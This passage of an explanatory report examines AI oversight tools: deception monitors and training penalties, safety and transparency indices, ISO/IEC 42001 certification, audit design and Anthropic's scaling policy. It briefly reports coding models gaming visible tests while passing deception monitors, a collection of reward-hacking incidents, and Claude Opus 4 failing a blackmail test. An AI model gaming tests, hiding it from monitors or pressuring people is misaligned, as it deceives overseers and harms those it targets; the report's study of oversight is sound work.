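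There is limited evidence that penalties have this effect in practice. Hochberg reanalysed 266 published training runs in which coding models could see some of the tests for their work but not others. Monitors had scored the models for signs of deception. In 75 of the 119 runs with low scores, the model's pass rate was over 10 percentage points higher on the visible tests than on the full set, so a low score was not enough to establish good behaviour. But heavier penalties were associated with smaller gaps. The gap exceeded 30 points in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty and in 13 of 90 with the heaviest. Hochberg acknowledges that the data do not show that penalties increased concealment, and that nobody has tested his conditions on the training of language models.

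### Whether safety tests must wear out

In their essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Gasser and his co-authors argue more broadly that tests of AI will inevitably lose their value, because developers build models in response to the same tests that overseers rely on. They say that replacing each worn-out test with a better one only delays the problem. They want oversight bodies to check regularly whether a measure still measures what it was meant to, and to treat its failure as information about how developers and models have adapted. Every major set of tests would expire unless someone validated it again. Overseers would also use several measures that constrain one another, since a single combined score doesn't show when a model has improved in one respect and become worse in another.

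These proposals are sensible, but taking a test does not change a model's weights, so the essay overstates the mechanism when it says that models absorb a test's lessons while taking it. The developer has to train on the results or use them to choose between versions, and it can decide not to. Kutasov and colleagues show why that restraint is useful, since they had not trained on their audit and it could therefore expose the failure of the near-copies. Testers can restore some of the value of a measure that has become a target by comparing it with one that has not.

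Unseen tests still take place in artificial settings, so overseers also need evidence from real use. The essay cites a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release is underdeveloped and gets far fewer resources than testing beforehand. One source of evidence from real use is Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 incidents users reported in public posts. An AI classifier rated about a fifth of them significant or severe and labelled 6 per cent as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and users probably miss the best-concealed cases.

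Nobody can tell from such a collection whether models are improving without also knowing how much people use them. If reports double while use quadruples, the number of reports per use has halved. Developers have the usage figures and records of what they penalised or repaired. Hochberg wants them to report incidents, fixes and the results of independent checks to an outside body, but he finds that no existing body appears to have both the access and the authority to collect these reports from every developer.

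## Grading companies in public: transparency and safety indices

Anyone can publish grades for what AI developers choose to disclose, even though no outside body can make every developer report its incidents. Two sets of grades have run long enough to have a history. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere began the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023. It measures how much companies publish about their foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that people use to build other products. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, began its AI Safety Index in 2024 to grade how responsibly companies develop and release AI. Neither group can fine a company or stop a release, so any influence comes through the customers, journalists, employees and legislators who read the grades.

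### How a company earns a transparency point

The transparency index has 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question about what a company has made public. One is whether the company has disclosed how much energy it used to build its model. Written notes set out what a sufficient answer must contain. A company earns one point for a sufficient answer, whether the figure is high or low, and none otherwise. In the latest edition, 34 indicators concern the resources that go into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use.

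In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), each company that takes part writes a report on its flagship model, answering all 100 questions. Two researchers score each answer independently and settle disagreements by discussion, as they did for 138 of the 1,300 scores in 2025. The company then sees its draft scores and can correct mistakes, clarify its answers or disclose something new. In 2025, companies updated an average of 18.9 answers at this stage, and their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points.

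A company can also earn a point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. For example, a developer that rents its computing power may not know how much electricity it used.

### New disclosures in 2024

For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers scored ten companies using public information they had found themselves. The average score was 37. For the second, in May 2024, they asked companies to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information. Fourteen companies submitted reports, and the average rose to 58.

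*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The index clearly influenced these disclosures, because the information first appeared in reports that companies wrote for it. Some of it was valuable, such as the amount of computing power used to build a flagship model. Other information was easy to reveal. Several companies, for example, earned points by stating that they had not used human labour to create training data. All eight companies that were in both editions improved their scores, but AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 50 points and OpenAI only one.

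It is harder to tell whether a public grade makes a company more open. Bommasani and colleagues point to an audit of facial recognition that had a comparison group. In 2017 researchers found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later those three companies had narrowed the gaps considerably, while two companies that the first audit had not covered had gaps as large as the original ones.

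On the transparency index, by contrast, the eight companies with an earlier grade averaged about 58 points in 2024, as did the six newcomers. The newcomers had also volunteered to take part and could read the questions in advance, so the index may have influenced both groups. But the scores provide no evidence that an earlier grade made a company more open.

### The fall in 2025

In December 2025 the average dropped to 41, close to where it had started. Much of the drop came from changes to the index. Nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and several others became stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, even if the description was incomplete, but now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

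The set of companies changed too. The two highest scorers of 2024 were absent, and four companies with an average score of 22 joined. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell only from 55 to 49, so the change in companies accounts for most of the 17-point drop.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to write their own reports also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers used public information to write reports for six companies that did not. Those reports averaged 25 points, while the seven that companies wrote themselves averaged 54. On six indicators where a company must have released something publicly to earn the point, such as the model's weights, the companies without their own reports averaged 3.5 points and the others 4.6. That gap is much smaller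 than the overall one, which suggests that writing a report raises the score considerably, though companies that decline may also be more secretive.

Six companies appeared in all three editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
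| Average of the six | 36 | 54 | 43 |

*Some scores are calculated from published changes between editions. The researchers wrote Anthropic's 2025 report, with feedback from the company. Sources: Wan and colleagues; Bommasani and colleagues.*

All six scored lower in 2025 than in 2024. Meta and OpenAI, which led this group in 2023, finished last and second to last. Every company faced the same questions, so stricter questions cannot explain the change in ranking.

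The clearest evidence of a real decline comes from companies that disclosed less on questions they had answered before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 and gave no answer in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta had reported using 16,000 chips of a particular type, but in 2025 it gave only the type and the total hours of use, not the number of chips. These companies had released new flagship models and disclosed less about them than about the old ones, without retracting their earlier answers.

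Google argued that disclosing details of its computing power could help competitors work out its methods, and Anthropic gave a similar explanation for withholding information on 27 of the indicators. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data.

The December 2025 edition remains the latest. Wan and colleagues expect companies to disclose more about training data in the next one, because EU law now requires a public summary of it. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers 13 organisations and found uneven progress. It also noted that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct disclosures to private channels.

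### Do large developers only avoid the bottom?

The 2025 index covered five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one.

IBM, also a large company, scored 95, the highest in the index's history. It even published the cost of building its model, about $10 million. IBM sells mainly to businesses and markets its models as trustworthy, so it has a reason to seek a high score. The two runners-up, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to businesses, but so does Amazon, which scored 39. IBM's model was also small, and developers disclose least about the models that outsiders believe used the most computing power, perhaps because companies at the frontier have more secrets to protect.

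At the other end, xAI was competing at the frontier and scored 14. The threat of a low score was evidently not enough to make it disclose more. Meta accepted a fall from 60 to 31. Microsoft, another member of the Forum, declined to take part and received no score, so it avoided the risk of a low one without disclosing anything. Declining does not reliably prevent a low score, because the researchers graded xAI without its cooperation.

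The suggestion is therefore better as a description of the middle of the table than as an explanation. Wan and colleagues conclude that the wide range of scores mostly reflects how much each company prioritizes transparency.

### Seven experts and nine companies

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers more than disclosure and relies more on judgement. Staff at the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators, from public documents, news reports and a questionnaire sent to the companies. Seven outside experts in AI and its governance then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best.

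The six domains are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety means preparing for extreme risks from AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The experts decide for themselves how much each indicator counts within a domain. The institute averages their grades for each domain, then averages the six domain grades to get the overall score.

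In the first edition (2024), Anthropic received a C and the other five companies got D+ or lower, including Meta, which failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The latest two editions compare as follows.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Answered the 2026 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
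| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

*Scores use the American scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and an F 0. Source: Future of Life Institute.*

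Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. xAI and DeepSeek fell further, because a D starts at 1.0. Existential safety was the weakest domain, where no company scored above a D+ and six failed.

The Future of Life Institute hopes that the comparison will create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". News coverage does single out poor performers, as *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) did with Meta, DeepSeek and xAI.

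### Who persuaded Anthropic to publish its whistleblowing policy?

A whistleblowing policy sets out how employees can report safety concerns and how they are protected from retaliation. The safety index grades companies on whether they publish such a policy, and Anthropic published its own after several editions had graded it without one. This is the most promising case of a grade changing a company's conduct, though pressure also came from elsewhere.

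In 2025 OpenAI was the only major AI company with a published whistleblowing policy. *Call on AI companies*, an appeal by campaigners, attributes this to an earlier controversy over clauses that restricted staff from criticising the company. It also cites the AI Safety Index's finding that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others had published no such policy. The appeal was part of a campaign that the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit, launched in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories.

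The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records that, before the December 2025 grades came out, Anthropic told the institute in a questionnaire that it planned to share more of its whistleblowing policy soon. Anthropic had published the policy by the time of the 2026 edition. California also passed a law in 2025 protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, which gave developers another reason to review their rules.

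The record shows that the index included questions about the policy and provided evidence for the campaign, but not that Anthropic would have kept the policy private without a grade. Other companies faced the same grading and the same campaign, yet the initiative (AIWI) noted after Anthropic's publication that four of the six major companies still had not published their policies. One unnamed company had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information. Publication did not visibly improve Anthropic's overall grade, which was C+ both before and after.

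Other improvements are even harder to attribute to public grading. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. But reviewers noticed a change of attitude after Meta reshuffled its leadership, and the institute links the industry's more detailed frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

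Interviews could help separate these causes. Bommasani and colleagues describe a study of Ranking Digital Rights, an older index of technology companies' policies on privacy and free expression. The researcher read the index's internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced the companies. Similar interviews at AI developers could establish who proposed a disclosure and whether anyone mentioned the grade.

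### Effort on the questionnaire

The five companies that answered the institute's 2026 questionnaire took the first five places. Answering is itself one of the index's 37 indicators, so part of their advantage is built in. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) also told companies that they could use it to "showcase additional information" for the experts to consider. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, so the pattern does not prove that answering raised their grades. Z.ai, the lowest-ranked company that answered, beat Alibaba Cloud, the highest-ranked company that did not, by only 0.01.

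The raters regard such participation as a benefit. The institute's press release for the December edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), called the participation of five companies "a win for transparency". The institute publishes the companies' answers in full, so outsiders can examine them. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted reports from companies, because their own searches might miss information and because writing a report gave companies a chance to disclose more.

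This defence is stronger for the transparency index, because a company that works harder on its report and publishes more has done what the index is meant to encourage. Answers about safety practices, however, are useful only to the extent that they are true, and the institute acknowledges that it cannot check individual claims and must assume that official reports are truthful.

Companies can also stop cooperating when they dislike their grades. In 2026 xAI did not return the questionnaire, for the first time since the index began. Its reasons are unclear, but raters who depend on voluntary answers have to consider whether harsher grading will leave them with less information.

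### Whose weights?

The safety index gives all six domains equal weight, so information sharing counts as much as existential safety. Someone worried mainly about catastrophe might object, as might someone who cares more about present harms. A reader can estimate the effect of the weighting by converting each published letter grade to the lowest score that earns it. Anthropic then averages 2.55 over all six domains and OpenAI 2.10. Without governance and information sharing, the averages fall to 2.25 and 1.98. Anthropic's lead shrinks from 0.45 to about 0.28, but it stays first and Google DeepMind third.

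The ranking at the top therefore holds up fairly well against this objection. The choice of indicators is also open to dispute. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely, but a company may take safety seriously and still oppose such a ban. The institute lets experts choose their own weights within each domain. It accepts that this makes the grades less consistent because it wants the experts to use their specialist judgement. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the experts disagreed.

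The transparency index gives every indicator one point to avoid discretionary weights, but equal weighting is also a choice, since it makes a change log count as much as an account of where the training data came from. The researchers' centre at Stanford has partnerships with Google and IBM, and one of the researchers joined Google in October 2025, after which he took no further part in the index. The researchers say these ties did not affect the scores.

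### Disclosure and safety

A company can earn every available transparency point while fully describing a dangerous practice. The safety index's grades combine technical tests with governance, policy and openness, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that they do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

The raters mostly agree that their ratings depend on what companies disclose. Wan and colleagues claim to measure only transparency, which they value because it helps outsiders hold companies to account. AIWI's *Publish your whistleblowing policies* says that AIWI can rate a company's whistleblowing system only once the policy is public.

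The Future of Life Institute tries to go further by comparing companies' policies with their conduct. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the experts marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. In 2026 the institute added indicators for serious incidents and military use. Companies can't improve this evidence as easily by writing better documents, but the institute depends on journalists and courts to find out what happened. The same domain also relies on safety benchmarks, which the institute calls a floor rather than a full picture.

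A company can earn a good grade for a detailed safety framework even after weakening the commitments in it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. One expert said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's framework received a B-, the highest grade in that domain, because the experts found it the most detailed.

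## Certificates and the people who issue them: ISO/IEC 42001

The Future of Life Institute has to trust much of what companies tell it. An auditor with access to a company can read its internal records and ask staff whether they follow the written policy. If the auditor is satisfied, the company gets a certificate to show its customers. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system*, usually known by its number, ISO/IEC 42001, is the first international standard for certifying how organisations manage AI. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published it in December 2023, and any organisation that makes or uses AI can apply it.

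### What the standard requires

A management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures that an organisation uses to pursue its aims. ISO/IEC 42001 requires senior managers to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must then assess the risks of its AI, decide how to treat them, and assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society. It must also keep records, monitor how well the management system works and run internal audits. If it fails to meet a requirement, it must correct the failure and deal with the cause.

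An annex lists controls, which are measures for managing risks, such as procedures for managing data. Organisations don't have to adopt all of them. Each organisation writes a "statement of applicability" listing the controls it considers necessary and its reasons for including or excluding controls. The organisation also sets its own objectives and decides which of its activities the management system covers.

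ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum level of accuracy or safety. Suppose two companies sell chatbots that answer questions about medicines, and one aims to get no more than 1 per cent of answers wrong while the other accepts 10 per cent. Both could earn a certificate if they have assessed the risk, can justify their decisions and act when they miss their own targets. According to a note to the standard's definition of a control, controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

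### Getting and keeping a certificate

A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, usually a private firm, because ISO and IEC write the standard but do not certify anyone. The certification body normally audits the company in two stages. Its auditors first check whether the company's documents meet the requirements, then interview staff and sample records to see whether the company works as the documents describe. A certificate usually lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit that covers part of the system, and they repeat the full audit before renewing the certificate.

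Because auditors check only a sample of records, even a careful auditor can miss a problem. If 50 of a company's 1,000 release decisions lack the required risk assessment, an auditor who picks 20 at random has about a 35 per cent chance of picking none of the 50.

Anthropic has held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate since January 2025, issued by Schellman, a certification body accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Anthropic (2025) called it "independent validation" of the company's framework for identifying and reducing risks, described its scope only as "our AI management system", and directed readers to the company's Trust Center for the certificate itself. On its support site, Anthropic lists the certificate among the credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work, and sends users of the consumer versions to a different page. A buyer should therefore check which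 products and activities a certificate covers.

Later in 2025 Anthropic published its blackmail test, which Claude Opus 4 failed badly. The result is consistent with the certificate, because a good management system should find such failures and respond to them. But a customer who took the certificate as assurance about the model's behavior had misunderstood it.

### A stronger incentive in European law

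A 42001 certificate may help a company win customers, but it does not establish that the company complies with the EU's AI Act. The Act imposes duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring and law enforcement, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider can meet these duties in its own way, but it must then show that its methods are good enough. If it follows a harmonised standard instead, it gains a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it does not.

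CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies that work together, write these standards at the European Commission's request. The Commission then reviews each one, according to its *General FAQ*. If it decides the standard accurately reflects the law, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal, which brings the presumption into effect. The Commission made its request in May 2023, according to its Joint Research Centre. The first standard, EN 18286, took more than three years. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October.

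EN 18286 covers only the Act's requirement for a quality management system, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says, "This standard changes everything". The drafts on risk management (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, 2026) and keeping logs (CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*) went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. The expected publication date for the draft on keeping logs is 30 May 2027.

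Slow progress on the standards has already delayed parts of the AI Act. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. In the preamble, legislators explained that late standards and late preparations by national governments had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices.

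CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a decision to save time by letting a draft skip the final vote if the earlier round of comments is favourable. The drafting committee would then deal with those comments in the next version. The two bodies call this exceptional and temporary, but a company could gain legal protection by following a text with unresolved objections. In a case before the European Ombudsman, the complainant had questioned the Commission about the standards bodies' transparency rules and the range of experts on the committee.

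EN 18286 deals more directly with the product than 42001 does. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) explain in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* that 42001 is about whether an organisation governs its AI responsibly, while EN 18286 is about whether each of a provider's systems will comply with the Act throughout its life. EN 18286 has requirements for reporting serious incidents, for example, and 42001 has no equivalent. The two overlap heavily on leadership, planning and documents, so a company with a 42001 certificate has already done part of the work EN 18286 requires.

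The new standard is less useful to developers of general-purpose models, for which the EU has a separate Code of Practice. Naderi and colleagues estimate that, for a provider with no high-risk systems, about 47 per cent of the clauses can be assessed as they stand, 37 per cent need reinterpreting and 16 per cent lose their content. They warn that a certificate for such a provider could be almost empty unless it comes with clear declarations.

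All three work for BSI, a British company that sells certification. They also tell potential customers in their presentation that any provider or deployer of high-risk AI "will be required to undergo a third-party conformity assessment". But the Act lets providers of most of the listed uses, including hiring, assess their own systems.

### The record of ISO 14001

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to know whether certified developers behave better. The best available comparison is ISO 14001, an older standard for environmental management. Both standards specify how an organisation should manage itself but let it set its own targets, so a factory certified under ISO 14001 may still pollute heavily.

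*Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after accounting for past emissions, compliance records and the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to join. The "weak sword" is the programme's weak monitoring and punishment, which apparently did not stop it from helping. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, also by Potoski and Prakash, studied about 3,700 facilities and found that joining also improved compliance with government regulations.

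Other researchers found no effect. Nemati, Zheng and Hu list several such studies in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* and suggest that some heavy polluters may seek a certificate to reduce public pressure and avoid inspections. If so, the benefit could depend on why a company sought certification.

Certification can also mean different things in different companies. *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, a case study of nine certified Canadian organisations, found that adopting the standard tended to produce "ceremonial behaviour" meant to give the appearance of conformity. Strict compliance often brought real improvements, but these were mainly technical and administrative. In most of the organisations, daily practice remained somewhat detached from the written system, which employees understood only vaguely. Nine organisations are too few to show how common this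 detachment is, but it offers one explanation for the mixed results. Facilities that build the standard into their daily work are more likely to report environmental improvements than those that mostly keep it on paper.

The American studies were possible because researchers had pollution and compliance records for both certified and uncertified facilities. To test 42001 in the same way, researchers would need comparable records of harm from the AI products of both certified and uncertified developers.

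### The Gujarat audit experiment

An auditor's incentives partly determine whether an audit catches a system that exists only on paper. The best evidence on these incentives comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit by an outside firm. The plants chose and paid the auditors.

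As safeguards, the scheme required audit teams to be recertified every two years, let a firm audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and allowed auditors who filed inaccurate reports to be stripped of their licence. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

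Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly chose about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to operate under new rules for two years. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant under the new rules, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.

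In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500. The average stayed at 45,000 rupees, so the total cost did not rise.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked plants still audited under the old rules, whose auditors did not know their readings might be checked. These auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the back-checks found 59 per cent above it. Most of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, much as the altered English ambulance times were just under eight minutes.

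| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

*The last figure is calculated from the published estimates. Source: Duflo and colleagues.*

Honest readings could also fall just below a limit if plants cleaned up only as much as they had to, but then the back-checks should have clustered there too. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

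### Cleaner plants and an unfinished reform

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Part of this difference comes from a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, describes the result as a 28 per cent cut in air and water pollutants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution alone was small and not statistically significant.

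The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed either. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, apparently because an accurate report changed a plant's behaviour mainly when it was likely to lead to a severe penalty. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, over 70 per cent of the actions it took were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's electricity. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, the share was under 10 per cent.

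Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say exactly how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which suggests this part mattered. They argue that the parts also support one another. Without back-checks, for instance, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. They tentatively estimate the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300, but these figures depend on strong assumptions.

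In 2015, Gujarat introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state, which made auditors more independent. But *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), by 3ie, which had funded the study, reports that four years later the regulator had still not introduced the on-site back-checks that would show whether auditors were telling the truth. Officials gave no reason, though 3ie suggests that limited resources and the influence of existing auditors may have played a part.

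### Who should choose an AI developer's auditor?

Duflo and colleagues list ISO 14001 certification among the markets where the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor, and they knew of no audit market that worked differently. A company that wants a 42001 certificate also chooses and pays its certifier. This gives certifiers the same incentive as Gujarat's auditors, because a certifier known for refusing certificates will find it harder to attract clients. Nothing suggests that Schellman was lenient with Anthropic, and an accreditation body oversees its work, but Gujarat's auditors also had a regulator that could take away their licences.

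One counterargument is that certifiers also need to be credible. This could matter more in AI, where a few large certifiers would each have a lot of business to lose if a scandal made their certificates worthless. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in markets with few auditors, but cite recent American financial history as evidence that it is not enough without regulatory oversight.

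The outside body that Hochberg proposed in 2026 would have to decide who chooses and pays AI developers' assessors. It could follow the Gujarat design by collecting fees from all developers, randomly assigning an assessor to each, and sending a second assessor to repeat a sample of the work.

A second assessor could easily rerun a safety test or check whether it took place before a model's release. Judgements about management are harder to repeat, because two competent auditors may disagree in good faith about whether a risk assessment is good enough, whereas engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar readings. Paying auditors for agreement on such questions might teach them to give the most predictable answer. Back-checks should therefore concentrate on facts and test results.

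European product law already has something similar. Naderi and colleagues explain that a notified body, an assessor authorised under EU law, must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. However, the Act generally lets the provider choose the notified body when its system needs one.

Cost is a serious objection for small companies. If a back-check costs as much as the original assessment, repeating a fifth of the assessments adds 20 per cent to the bill. A central fund could charge developers according to their revenue, so that a start-up would pay less than Google. The Gujarat estimate of costs and benefits is little help, because inspecting a textile plant for three days a year is much simpler than assessing an AI developer.

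Confidentiality is harder to deal with, because developers already keep technical details from the public graders. Sharing such details with an assessor who keeps them secret is less risky than publishing them, but random assignment could send a developer an assessor who had just worked for a rival. Developers could be allowed to reject assessors with a specific conflict of interest, with one of the rest then chosen at random. Frequent rotation would also give more people access to secrets, and each new assessor would need time to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better for complex audits. The assessor could publish conclusions without the confidential evidence behind them, but the public would then have to trust the assessor, so back-checks by someone else with access would be more important.

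An honest assessment also needs someone to act on it. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. The 42001 certificate is voluntary, so a developer that loses it can keep selling its models to customers who don't require it.

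## Safety thresholds that companies set for themselves

ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. For the gravest risks, several AI developers have announced in advance which model abilities would require them to act. These policies, called safety frameworks, name a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and a way to test for it. They also set a threshold for that capability and describe the safeguards the developer must apply once a model crosses it.

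Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it wanted the policy to act as a "forcing function" on its own staff. If a model can't launch until the safeguards are ready, people who want to launch it have a reason to help finish them. Anthropic also hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies and that governments would eventually turn them into law.

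### The safeguards of May 2025

The policy had its clearest effect on conduct in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a chemical or biological weapon, so it activated a stricter set of safeguards known as AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These include classifiers, programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and it tightened its protection against theft of the model's weights.

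Anthropic reports that it developed its classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 standard. The order of events supports this account, since the company's policy set out requirements for ASL-3 before any model needed them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and some companies have since added classifiers for biological weapons. No comparable developer lacks a framework, so there is no way to tell how many of these safeguards would have appeared anyway.

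Anthropic also relaxed the standard shortly before having to meet it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that on 14 May 2025, about a week before Opus 4 came out, the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not change the risk much. That reasoning may well be right, but a company that had found the old standard too hard to meet in time could have made the same change, and an outsider would struggle to tell the difference.

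### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 people

A test can rule out a dangerous capability only while models fail it. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was passing most of the tests Anthropic had. In biology, it reached the threshold on all but one of the ASL-3 tests, and it scored so high on the automated tests for the next level that those tests no longer provided useful evidence. In one trial, people with access to the model did about twice as well on a creative biology task as people without it, though experts did not think any single plan was likely to succeed.

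A model that passes every quick test might be dangerous, or it might have only textbook knowledge that would not get anyone through the laboratory work. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

The policy also had a threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Most of the automated tests for this were also too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The company reported that none of them believed the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better supporting software.

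The first answers had been less clear. Eleven of the 16 thought replacement unlikely, three thought it likely with improvements, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, and each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The misunderstandings may have been genuine. But as far as Anthropic's account shows, it followed up only the answers that pointed towards stricter safeguards, so it would not have found mistakes among the eleven who thought replacement unlikely.

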